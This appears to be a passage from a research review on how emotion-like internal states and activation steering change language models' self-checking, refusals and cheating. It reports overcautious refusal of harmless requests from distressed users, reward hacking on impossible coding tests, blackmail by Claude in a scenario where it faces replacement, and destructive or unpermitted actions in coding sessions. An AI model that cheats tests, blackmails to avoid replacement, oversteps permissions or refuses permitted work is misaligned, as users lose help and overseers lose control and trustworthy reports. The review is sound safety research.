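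Whether a long trace signals failure also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that unusually long traces were a sign of failure in DeepSeek-R1 but barely so in Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which was right 84.4 percent of the time in the longest tenth of its traces. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found no significant difference in the density of self-correction between right and wrong traces on two reasoning tasks, once length and question were held fixed. Frequent use of "Wait" in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

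The most direct way to measure the harm from further checking is to let a model continue after it reaches a right answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin found 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer, and generated four new continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the points, so all the losses came from the other 31.

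Stopping early can therefore improve accuracy only slightly. A rule with access to the right answers that stopped each trace at the best moment would have added 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for the seven-billion-parameter one, though it would have saved 39 percent of the tokens. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) gives higher estimates for six models, including the same seven-billion-parameter one. Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 13.4 points after its peak, and 64 percent of the thinking tokens came after that point. These estimates of the loss are probably too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true peak.

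Zhou, Rong and Lin also planted false doubts at 90 of the points where the model had the right answer. They inserted a remark beginning "Wait, I made an error earlier" and supplied a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2 percent of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6 percent of the time when it could continue, compared with 94.4 percent without the remark. A single false doubt did little lasting harm when the model could check it. Under constant steering, as in the maze experiment, the doubt doesn't fade this way.

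### Training a model to backtrack

The best evidence for backtracking comes from training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, wrote artificial solutions to three kinds of puzzle, each with a chosen number of wrong turns followed by a return to the last good step. They trained small models on these solutions and then used reinforcement learning. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B in percent:

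| Puzzle | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D, the easiest | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Countdown | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Sudoku, the hardest | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |

In Countdown, a game where the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, one backtrack per example raised accuracy by 30.8 points, but three made it lower than with none. The zero scores on Sudoku probably reflect unstable training, since a larger Qwen model scored 20.8 percent with one backtrack and 28.0 percent with ten. That model also did best with five, at 32.1 percent.

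Answers to these puzzles are unusually easy to check. A repeated digit in a Sudoku row proves that something is wrong, and a correct Countdown solution visibly reaches the target. The model can therefore correct many errors (high c) while rarely abandoning a right answer (low b). Factual questions have no such test, so the same amount of backtracking might help much less.

Training on traces with more reflection can also make a model more accurate without making it better at correcting itself. Kang and colleagues cut traces off at different points, from the first proposed answer to the sixth, and trained two small models on equal numbers of tokens from each version. The models trained on the longest version were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and reflection for 0.3. Adding more examples of successful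 corrections to the training data did not make the models better at correcting their own errors.

According to the formula, first answers are also a better target for training. Final accuracy is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c, where p is first-answer accuracy, b is the chance that a check spoils a right answer, and c is the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Each point of first-answer accuracy therefore adds 1 − b − c points to the final score. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, points out that rewarding the final answer gives a model less incentive to be right the first time as it gets better at correcting itself. Choosing models by how much they improve on reflection is even worse, because a model can score well by starting with more errors to fix.

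Reasoning before answering often helps even where checking a finished answer adds little. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), turning on GPT-5's reasoning raised its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 20.1 to 41.4 percent and reduced its false answers from 24.5 to 14.9 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy also rose, from 12.6 to 22.4 percent, but its false answers rose from 29.1 to 48.1 percent. Reasoning apparently led Gemini to answer questions it would otherwise have declined, so more thinking doesn't always make a model more cautious.

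## Emotional requests and the refusal of harmless questions

In the maze experiment, the punishment vector made models refuse more harmless requests. A user's distress may have a similar effect without any steering. In a November 2026 study, a small model refused harmless requests more often when the user sounded distressed. But in an April study, steering three models toward more activated emotions made them refuse less, even though distress is an activated emotion. Both studies tested two of the same models, so the choice of model can't explain the conflict.

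### Refusal rates of current models

XSTest dates from 2023, and OR-Bench, a much larger test of over-refusal, from 2024. Developers now also report refusal rates on questions of their own. In September 2026, Anthropic published rates for harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. The table shows the percentage that each model refused, without a system prompt and with the one from Anthropic's chat site:

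| Model | All subjects, no prompt | All subjects, chat site | Self-harm, no prompt | Self-harm, chat site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.43 |

Users who ask about self-harm are especially likely to be distressed, yet the models refused fewer than one in 200 harmless requests on the subject. With the system prompt, Fable 5.1 also replied safely to 100 percent of risky self-harm requests, up from 99.30 percent, so the few extra refusals may have come with a small gain in safety.

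In longer conversations about self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately only 60 percent of the time without the system prompt and 94 percent with it. Anthropic's reviewers mainly faulted the model for sometimes validating self-harm as a way of coping. With distressed users, the model seems more likely to be too accommodating than too reluctant.

Provider filters can also block harmless requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its added safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that these two newest models are also the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity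 and biology safeguards on Fable. Fable could therefore block more requests than Mythos even if their internal states were the same.

Anthropic's tests don't compare calm and distressed versions of the same request, so a low average could hide an effect of distress. Even if distress quadrupled Opus 5's refusals, the rate without a system prompt would stay below half a percent. Such an effect would be easier to see in smaller models that refuse more often.

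### A distressed sentence before the same request

Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *EmoRSS* on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They took 512 requests, half of them harmful, from XSTest, OR-Bench and two other sets. They placed a short first-person statement before each request, leaving the request itself unchanged. One distressed statement reads "My thoughts are racing. I feel deeply distressed." Its calm counterpart reads "My thoughts are calm. I feel balanced."

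A human rater and GPT-4o scored the distressed openings 2.73 points higher for distress on a five-point scale. In a sample of 64 complete pairs, neither rated the opening as changing what the user asked for or whether the request was harmful. The researchers used half of the requests to develop a treatment and tested the models on the other half, which contained 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests.

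Refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.73 to 22.92 percent in Qwen and from 18.23 to 21.35 percent in Llama. These percentages are averages over three question sets of different sizes. The raw counts rose from 8 to 27 in Qwen and from 22 to 25 in Llama. Llama's increase could easily be due to chance, so most of the evidence comes from Qwen.

Both versions of each request open with a sentence about the user's feelings, which is a sensible control for the added sentence. However, the experiment has no version without an opening, so part of the difference could come from the calm sentence, if a user who sounds balanced seems less risky than one who doesn't mention their feelings.

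The distress is also the user's, and the model may have learned to refer distressed people to professional help without entering a negative state itself. In one example, Llama explained to a calm user how to write a story that resembles a deception, but told a distressed user that it couldn't help and suggested a mental health professional. This refusal looks more like a misplaced crisis response than the self-doubt that the punishment vector produced.

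### Apologies and reassurance

Miao and colleagues intended to count every reply that failed to answer the question, including those that only reassured the user. But their program searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry" near the start of short replies and at the very start of long ones. It therefore missed most replies that only reassured the user, and it counted some that opened with an apology and then answered the question.

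These errors inflated Qwen's refusal count. When the researchers sorted its 128 replies to distressed but harmless requests by content, they found 110 answers, 10 replies that offered sympathy without an answer, and 8 explicit refusals. The program had counted 27 refusals, so at least nine of those replies answered the question. Many of them probably began with something like "I'm sorry you're feeling this way".

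The paper does not report the same sorting for the calm requests, so the real size of Qwen's increase is unknown. If the program's count of eight unanswered calm requests is right, distress added ten unanswered requests rather than nineteen, which would still more than double the failures. For Llama, the program's count of 25 refusals matched the sorting, which also found five sympathetic replies that gave no answer.

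A separate opening sentence is also an unusual way to express distress, so the researchers had Qwen rewrite the requests to spread the emotion through the whole message. Explicit refusals became rare (7 of Llama's 124 replies and 2 of Qwen's), but 34 of Llama's replies and 36 of Qwen's acknowledged the distress without addressing the request. Counting both failures, Llama left 33 percent of the harmless requests unanswered and Qwen 31 percent, while the program reported refusal rates of 7.26 and 5.65 percent.

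This test didn't include calm rewrites for comparison, so it can't show how many of the deflections were caused by distress. The rewriting may also have made the practical request less prominent, and a person might respond to the distress first too. Still, emotional users who send messages like these are more likely to get sympathy without an answer than an outright refusal, so a benchmark that searches for "I can't" would miss most of these failures.

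### The shift toward refusal inside the model

Miao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would refuse a calm request, using the model's activations just before it began its reply. They took the direction the classifier relied on as the refusal direction, instead of finding one by subtracting averages. They measured positions along it in units of the standard deviation across calm requests.

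Distress moved harmless requests toward refusal by 0.16 units in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen, but hardly moved harmful requests (−0.04 and +0.01). The internal shifts were about the same size in the two models, although the increase measured by the phrase counter was much larger in Qwen.

A shift of 0.21 along this direction is also too small to explain Qwen's increase. When the researchers pushed Qwen a full unit toward refusal, its refusal rate stayed at 5.73 percent. They then looked for a wider set of patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features. They chose the 32 features most closely aligned with the refusal direction and steered along their combination. The table shows the percentage of harmless calm requests that each model refused after a push of one unit toward refusal:

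| Push toward refusal | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.23 | 5.73 |
| Random direction | 19.79 | 5.21 |
| Refusal direction | 22.92 | 5.73 |
| Random features | 22.40 | 5.21 |
| Refusal features | 32.81 | 12.50 |

The refusal features can cause refusals, since random features had a much smaller effect. The single direction had no more effect than random features in Llama and no effect in Qwen.

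To test whether distress acts through these features, the researchers measured the average change distress caused in them and subtracted that change from new distressed requests. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 22.92 to 18.75 percent, about a quarter of the way back to the calm level. Subtracting a random direction of the same length had no effect, while subtracting random features lowered the rate to 21.35 percent and subtracting the single refusal direction lowered it to 20.31 percent. In Llama, the rate fell from 21.35 to 20.83 percent, a difference of one request.

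The features therefore account for some of the effect in Qwen, but most of it remains unexplained. One reason may be that the selected features cover only 59 percent of the average shift along the refusal direction in Qwen, and 30 percent in Llama. Another may be the phrase counter, since removing a shift toward refusal wouldn't necessarily stop Qwen from saying that it is sorry to hear about the user's distress.

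Miao and colleagues also measured the odds that each model would begin its reply with a typical refusal word rather than a typical compliance word. Distress multiplied these odds by about 25 in Qwen and 2 in Llama. However, the odds poorly predicted whether the models refused. Llama favoured refusal words for 108 of the 128 harmless requests that expressed distress, of which it refused 25. Qwen did not favour refusal words for most of the requests it was counted as refusing.

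### Steering along valence and arousal

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered emotion inside the model without changing the request. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated they are). Fear and sadness are both unpleasant, but only fear is activated. Distress, as Miao and colleagues define it, is also unpleasant and activated.

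Sun and colleagues found these two dimensions using 211,225 texts with emotion labels. For each of 27 emotions, they computed a vector by subtracting a model's average activations on neutral texts from its average on texts with that emotion. They also asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal from −1 to +1. They then reduced the 27 vectors to their main patterns of variation. They fitted one weighted combination of those patterns to the valence ratings and another to the arousal ratings, which gave the two axes, and adjusted the arousal axis to be at right angles to the valence axis.

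The emotion vectors lie roughly on a circle in the plane formed by the two axes, much as emotions do in psychologists' diagrams of human emotion. Another team found a similar arrangement in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The evidence for the valence axis is stronger than the evidence for the arousal axis. Sun and colleagues compared the position of 44,728 words along each axis with human ratings of those words. The best correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Isolated words may carry little information about arousal. But Llama also rated only two emotions, sadness and disappointment, as having negative arousal, so steering toward low arousal might add something specific to those two.

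Arousal steering nevertheless had a consistent effect on refusal. This table gives Llama's results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests:

| Arousal steering | Probability that the first word is a refusal word | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| None | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

Harmless requests showed the same pattern. At −0.45, the strongest setting, refusals on XSTest rose from 8 to 86 percent. Steering along random directions changed the refusal rate by only two or three percentage points. However, at a strength of 0.45, 29 to 71 percent of the replies under arousal steering were abnormal text. The moderate settings are better evidence, because fewer than 2 percent of replies were abnormal at strengths up to 0.20.

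The Qwen models needed much stronger steering. At a steering strength of +3.0, refusals of harmful requests fell from 89.5 to 67.0 percent in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Fewer than 1 percent of Qwen3-14B's replies were abnormal, compared with 17 percent of Qwen3-8B's.

Higher arousal also made Llama more sycophantic, meaning it more often chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion. On political questions, the share of matching answers rose from 78 to 84 percent at +0.30 and fell to 61 percent at −0.30. On philosophical questions, it ranged only from 65 to 71 percent. Sun and colleagues say the behavioural effects replicate in all three models, but their detailed results for the Qwen models cover only refusal.

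Arousal thus seems to affect a model's general readiness to go along with the user, whether by answering a harmful question or agreeing with an opinion. Valence had less consistent effects. Steering Llama toward unpleasant emotions raised refusals on XSTest from 8 to 55 percent, and steering toward pleasant ones lowered them to 2 percent, but the other refusal tests didn't show such a clear pattern.

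### The odds of refusal words

Sun and colleagues propose that emotional steering works by changing the odds of particular words. Llama's refusals are very formulaic, with "I can't" appearing in 77.1 percent of them and in none of its compliant replies, which more often opened with "Here" or "Yes". If steering along the arousal axis makes "can't" less likely and "Here" more likely, it will reduce refusals even if the model's assessment of the request doesn't change.

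To test how much these words matter, the researchers held 21 typical words at the scores they received at the first position of each reply. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5 to 26.0 percent. Doing the same with 21 random words had no effect. A refusal seems to depend on the model continuing to favour such words after the reply has begun.

The same test doesn't show that steering acts only through these words. Arousal steering at −0.10 normally raised refusals by 3.5 points, from 86.5 to 90.0 percent. With the scores of the 21 words held fixed, it raised them by 18 points, from 26.0 to 44.0 percent. The gap between steered and unsteered replies therefore grew, although Sun and colleagues describe the steering effect as collapsing. The fixed scores may have included some of the steering's effect on the first word.

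The positions of the words are also evidence that word odds aren't the whole explanation. Refusal words are at −0.011 on valence and −0.007 on arousal, and compliance words are at +0.012 and about 0. The groups therefore differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal, so on that explanation alone, valence should control refusal at least as well as arousal does. The paper also reports an angle between the groups that would make them differ mostly in arousal, but this angle doesn't match the coordinates.

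The steering probably works partly by changing word probabilities, and the same may be true of the punishment vector. Sun and colleagues do not claim this is the only mechanism.

### Why distress and arousal can have opposite effects

Anxious users got more refusals than calm ones, even though higher arousal appears to lower refusal, possibly because distress is also unpleasant. In Llama, negative valence raised refusals of harmless requests on XSTest by 47 percentage points. High arousal could lower them by at most 8 points, because the model's baseline refusal rate was only 8 percent. A mixture of the two could therefore easily raise refusals of harmless requests. Arousal could lower refusals of harmful requests by more, because models usually refuse those.

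Distressing text may also not move a model toward high arousal. Sun and colleagues placed 15 negative statements, such as "Your career is completely ruined", before requests, and all of them moved Llama's activations toward unpleasant valence and low arousal. The statement that caused the largest shift increased refusals by 30 percent. However, these statements mostly concern loss, so they are closer to sadness than to the racing thoughts in Miao's openings. Measuring those openings on the arousal axis would show whether anxious text also moves the model toward low arousal.

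There is a third possibility, which requires no appeal to valence. When Sun and colleagues added the vectors for six individual emotions to Llama, all six raised refusals of harmful requests, including joy and excitement:

| Added emotion (strength 0.10) | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 86.5% |
| Excitement | 90.5% |
| Fear | 90.5% |
| Joy | 91.5% |
| Disgust | 93.0% |
| Sadness | 93.0% |
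| Anger | 93.5% |

Llama rated excitement highest in arousal of all 27 emotions, yet adding the excitement vector had the opposite effect on refusal to steering toward high arousal. The way the researchers built the axes may explain this. Each emotion vector is a difference from neutral text, so it includes whatever emotional texts have in common. The researchers removed this common part by subtracting the average of all the emotion vectors before fitting the axes. Emotional content of any kind might therefore raise refusal, while higher arousal lowers it among equally emotional texts.

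If this explanation is right, an excited user would also get more refusals than a calm one. Miao and colleagues tested only distress, so their results can't show whether unpleasantness matters. Repeating the experiment with excited, sad and contented openings would separate the effects of valence, arousal and emotion in general.

Arousal steering strongly affected Llama, but a distressed user hardly did. Qwen3-8B responded more to the distressed user, but its refusals of harmful requests fell by only 2.5 points at an arousal strength of +1.0, even though that strength was more than twice the strongest setting for Llama. Steering strengths aren't directly comparable across models, but this pattern is hard to explain if a user's distress affects a model mainly by changing its arousal. A learned response to distressed people seems at least as plausible, and it could differ a lot between models.

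### Do the extra refusals make a model safer?

In Miao's experiment, neither model answered any of the 128 harmful requests from calm users. With distressed users, Llama still answered none and Qwen answered one. The extra refusals therefore did not measurably improve safety, but there was almost no room for improvement, and harder harmful requests might have given a different result.

The perfect score also makes it impossible to calculate d′, the measure of judgement, because z is infinite at 100 percent. The internal measurements hint more at slightly worse judgement than at a lower threshold for refusal, at least along this one direction. A lower threshold would be equivalent to moving all requests toward refusal by the same amount, but distress moved only the harmless ones. This brought the harmless and harmful groups about 0.20 units closer together in both models. Two groups of equal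 size can be at most two of these units apart, so the gap shrank by roughly a tenth or more.

Miao and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that stressful framing can increase the opposite error, making models more likely to comply with harmful requests. If the same framing also made a model refuse more harmless requests, both error rates would rise, which a shift in the refusal threshold alone can't cause. But the two effects come from different experiments, so it isn't clear that one kind of message causes both.

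Strong steering toward low arousal made Llama refuse more harmful requests, but it increased refusals of harmless ones far more. At a steering strength of −0.45, refusals rose from 86.5 to about 94 percent on HarmBench's harmful requests and from 8 to 86 percent on XSTest's harmless ones. When the two sets are treated as one test, the model became much worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests (d′ fell from about 2.5 to 0.5) and much readier to refuse (the threshold c fell from about 0.15 to −1.3). Abnormal text accounts for some of this change.

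### Side effects of steering against over-refusal

If distress causes needless refusals, a developer might try to steer the model away from them, but an ordinary refusal direction is an imprecise way to do this. When Sun and colleagues subtracted one at a strength of 0.30, Llama's refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5 to 2.0 percent. Adding it at 0.45 raised refusals on XSTest from 8.4 to 94.4 percent. Sycophancy fell whether they added or subtracted the direction.

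Miao's method, called EmoRSS, subtracts only the average change that distress causes in the 32 refusal features, multiplied by 20 in Llama and by 10 in Qwen. The researchers compared it with several existing methods on the distressed requests. The counts below are out of 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests, and use the phrase counter for refusals:

| Treatment | Llama: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Qwen: harmless refused | Qwen: harmful answered |
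|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| EmoRSS | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Removing a refusal direction | 28 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Suppressing refusal words (Self-CD) | 5 | 40 | 3 | 27 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 20 | 3 | 54 | 1 |

Self-CD led to the fewest refusals, but in Qwen it removed 24 refusals of harmless requests while adding 26 harmful answers, a result few developers would accept. The instruction helped Llama slightly but doubled Qwen's refusals. EmoRSS offered the best tradeoff, although with it Qwen gave harmful answers to three more requests.

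The benefit is smaller when the replies are sorted by content. With EmoRSS, Llama gave real answers to 112 harmless requests instead of 98, and Qwen to 119 instead of 110. Qwen's gain of nine answers is about half the drop of 17 refusals recorded by the phrase counter. Eighteen of Qwen's sympathetic answers also became plain ones, so part of the apparent improvement is probably dropped apologies. When the distress ran through the whole message, EmoRSS left 33 of 34 deflections in place in Llama and 31 of 36 in Qwen.

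The treatment also lowered Llama's refusals of calm harmless requests, from 18.23 to 4.17 percent, so its effect isn't specific to distress. At this strength, it seems to mostly make the model less inclined to refuse anything borderline. In Qwen, the refusal rate for calm requests stayed about the same, but accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 65.0 to 61.5 percent. Llama's accuracy rose slightly, from 58.4 to 60.3 percent.

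The restriction to refusal features matters. When the researchers subtracted the entire average effect of distress from Llama's activations at the same strength, the model refused only 1.56 percent of harmless requests, but its accuracy on MMLU dropped to 24.1 percent, about what it would get by guessing among four options. If the researchers had measured only refusals, this version would have ranked first.

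To remove the emotion without steering, the researchers had each model restate the request in neutral words and then answer its own restatement. In Qwen, refusals of harmless requests fell to 3.64 percent, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.52 to 7.81 percent. Removing the distress can't fully explain that rise, because Qwen answered none of the harmful requests when the user sounded calm. The rewriting probably also softened wording that had helped the model recognise the harm.

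## Desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5: a negative state that leads to cheating

Steering toward punishment or low value made models doubt their work, and a user's distress made at least one model refuse more often. Desperation can instead make a model reckless. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026), steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation made it cheat more often on programming tasks and resort to blackmail more often in a scenario set at a fictional company.

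### Vectors for 171 emotions

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud", and had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the pattern of activity characteristic of each one.

These vectors respond to more than emotional language. In one test, a user says they took some Tylenol and asks for advice. The researchers changed only the dose. As they raised it to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

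Similar emotions have similar vectors, and the vectors vary along dimensions of valence and arousal. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) replicated the valence result in two small open models. The direction along which the emotion vectors differed most correlated with valence at up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, so the valence pattern isn't unique to Claude.

The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to what the model is about to write, so a high desperation reading may reflect a story character's situation rather than the model's own.

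### Cheating after repeated failure

Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one task, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude first wrote a correct solution that was too slow. It then noticed that all the tests shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed them but didn't work for lists in general. Researchers call this reward hacking.

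Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. It fell once the shortcut passed the tests. Steering with this vector increased cheating across a set of similar tasks, while steering with the "calm" vector reduced it.

The model's wording did not reliably reveal its internal state. When the researchers reduced calm, the model cheated with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they added desperation, cheating increased just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical.

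Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues measured a similar effect in Qwen3.6-27B, using a task with contradictory tests that the model had instructions not to edit. The honest response is to report the contradiction. The table shows how often the model cheated after the researchers subtracted various directions, each at a quarter of the typical activation size:

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
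|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Difficult task with progress | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Task badness, emotional part only | 33% |
| Task badness, remainder only | 70% |

A random direction left the cheating rate unchanged. Nostalgia has no obvious connection to failing tests, yet subtracting it lowered the rate by 14 points, so part of the reduction may come from changing any emotion. Subtracting desperation lowered it more than twice as much. On another task, adding desperation raised cheating from 41 to 83 percent, and adding task badness raised it to 87 percent.

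The last two rows come from splitting task badness into the part that lies along 53 emotion vectors and the remainder, then steering with each at equal strength. The emotional part, a blend that includes desperation, shame and frustration, had the larger effect on cheating. Cheating therefore seems to depend on more than a representation of the task as impossible, although the result may not carry over to doubt or refusal. Nobody has split the maze experiment's punishment vector in this way.

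### Giving up on honest attempts

When task badness was subtracted at this strength, Qwen still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. Runs that ended in cheating did so at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering. Adding task badness made Qwen abandon honest fixes sooner.

This fits the idea that a negative state makes a model abandon its current approach. On a mathematics problem, the model can switch to another method or check. On a task with contradictory tests, every honest approach fails, and cheating may be the only option that appears to work. The same state could therefore cause backtracking on the mathematics problem and cheating on the task with contradictory tests.

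Task badness is much weaker in unsteered runs than under steering. Over the ten turns before Qwen cheated, it rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the typical activation size, roughly a tenth of the steering strength used in the table. In 73 percent of runs without cheating, it also reached the level at which other runs turned to cheating. A rise within a run separated the two groups better, with an AUROC of 0.77. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that task badness makes cheating more likely but that no fixed level triggers it.

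Results in two other models are mixed. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting desperation at the stronger of two settings lowered cheating from 42 to 28 percent, and subtracting task badness lowered it to 20. But neither changed cheating on a business task where the instructions didn't clearly forbid copying a competitor's work. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness lowered cheating from 18.7 to 4.0 percent, but one of two random directions lowered it further, to one run in 146. That direction also made the model reason for much longer and solve more problems honestly. The GPT-OSS result is therefore weak evidence that task badness in particular affects cheating.

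### Blackmail, nervousness and anger

In the blackmail test, Claude played Alex, an email assistant that read that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The "desperate" vector first became active as the model read the executive's desperate emails. It then spiked while the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail.

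An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of cases. Steering it toward desperation and away from calm raised this to 72 percent, and the opposite steering lowered it to zero (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*). The version Anthropic released rarely resorts to blackmail.

Valence alone can't explain these results. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant, but adding desperation increased blackmail, and so did reducing nervousness. Anthropic suggests the model became bolder because it was less hesitant. This is the closest Anthropic's account of the experiments comes to a finding about caution, since it doesn't report how often the model backtracked or refused harmless requests.

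Anger had a different effect. A moderate amount increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. The lower blackmail rate under strong anger therefore doesn't mean the model behaved better.

Fear and anger also had opposite effects on gambling in a small reasoning model. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B choices such as a guaranteed $5 or a 10 percent chance of $100. That gamble is worth $10 on average, and the model normally chose whichever option had the higher average. It almost never gambled when prompted to feel afraid, but when prompted to feel angry it gambled more than usual, even where the guaranteed amount was worth more. Steering the model's activations instead of prompting it had smaller effects, which still depended on how much the gamble was worth.

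Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so valence and arousal together don't predict whether a model becomes more cautious. The particular emotion matters too, perhaps because people in the training text typically avoid danger when afraid and confront it when angry. When a prompt gives the model an emotion, the model may also just be acting it out. In one example of this method, it reasons that the user wants it to show fear, so it should avoid gambles.

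### Calm and destructive actions

Calm reduced cheating and blackmail in Sonnet 4.5, but similar emotions made a later Claude model more reckless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examines actions such as deleting files without being asked to or overwriting another developer's work. The researchers cut off real coding sessions just before such an action and let an earlier version of the model continue.

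Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model less likely to stop and deliberate, and more likely to take a destructive action. Steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did steering toward being cautious, analytical or perfectionist. In unsteered sessions, pleasant emotions were also more active before the model took destructive actions than before it paused to think, while unpleasant emotions were less active.

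These results are good evidence that some negative states can make a model usefully careful, because the extra deliberation came with fewer harmful actions. Anthropic was somewhat surprised by the effect of pleasant emotions, and suggests a comparison with people, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act in a bad mood.

A related feature also caused refusals. The researchers amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code while the model was searching for login credentials it had no permission to use. The model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue. The ten emotion vectors most similar to this feature were all unpleasant and activated, but the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13, so most of the effect may come from the idea of risk rather than from emotion.

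The difference between the two Claude models may depend on when the bad action becomes attractive. In the impossible programming tasks, cheating is a last resort, so a calm model that keeps trying honest solutions cheats less. Deleting a file that is in the way is a quick first move, and a calm model may make it without thinking. Steering one model on both kinds of task would test this explanation against the simpler one that calm works differently in the two models.

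### Emotions or concepts of emotions

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these vectors should be called "functional emotions", Anthropic's term for them. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last throughout the episode. They argue that Claude's vectors only influence what it writes, as any other feature of the context would. They also point out that the same human emotion produces varied patterns of brain activity, so a consistent vector for fear looks more like a learned concept than an emotional state.

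The argument from consistency is fairly weak. Each vector summarises many stories, so it would look consistent even if individual instances of fear varied a lot. The argument about processing is stronger, especially since Anthropic found that the vectors follow the current text and don't persistently track Claude's state. But frustration made Mythos Preview deliberate more before acting, so it changed how the model approached the task as well as what it wrote. The effects on cheating and caution remain whether the vectors represent emotions or only concepts of them.

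### The opposite result in a small model

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, seems to contradict the finding that calm reduces cheating. In its experiment, Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, reads that it has failed to fix a program seven times and that its developers will replace it if the eighth attempt fails. The model can cheat by setting a variable that marks the solution as verified. Steering toward calm and confidence together raised cheating from 26 to 44 percent, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 4 percent.

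The full results are less clear. The study's calm vector runs from desperation to calm, so subtracting it pushes the model toward desperation. The table shows the percentage of responses with cheating on three versions of the task, with all steering at the same nominal strength:

| Way to cheat | No steering | Calm subtracted | Calm added | Calm and confidence subtracted | Calm and confidence added |
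|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the solution as verified | 26 | 28 | 22 | 4 | 44 |
| Copy a stored answer | 46 | 24 | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Report success to a server | 56 | not tested | 55 | not tested | 43 |

Calm alone hardly changed the results on the first task, and the small differences are in the same direction as in Claude. The increase to 44 percent appeared only when the study also added confidence. On the second task, every kind of steering reduced cheating, regardless of direction. This looks more like a general disturbance than an effect of emotion.

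Confidence could explain the increase on the first task. The prompt describes the variable as an override for "verified solutions", and a model that is sure of its fix may consider it verified. This would resemble the earlier finding that models check less when their confidence is raised. But a confident model might also be expected to report success to a server, and the same steering lowered cheating on that task. The calm and confidence vectors are nearly the same (cosine similarity 0.88), so the study can't cleanly separate their effects. Combining them may mostly have produced stronger steering in the same direction.

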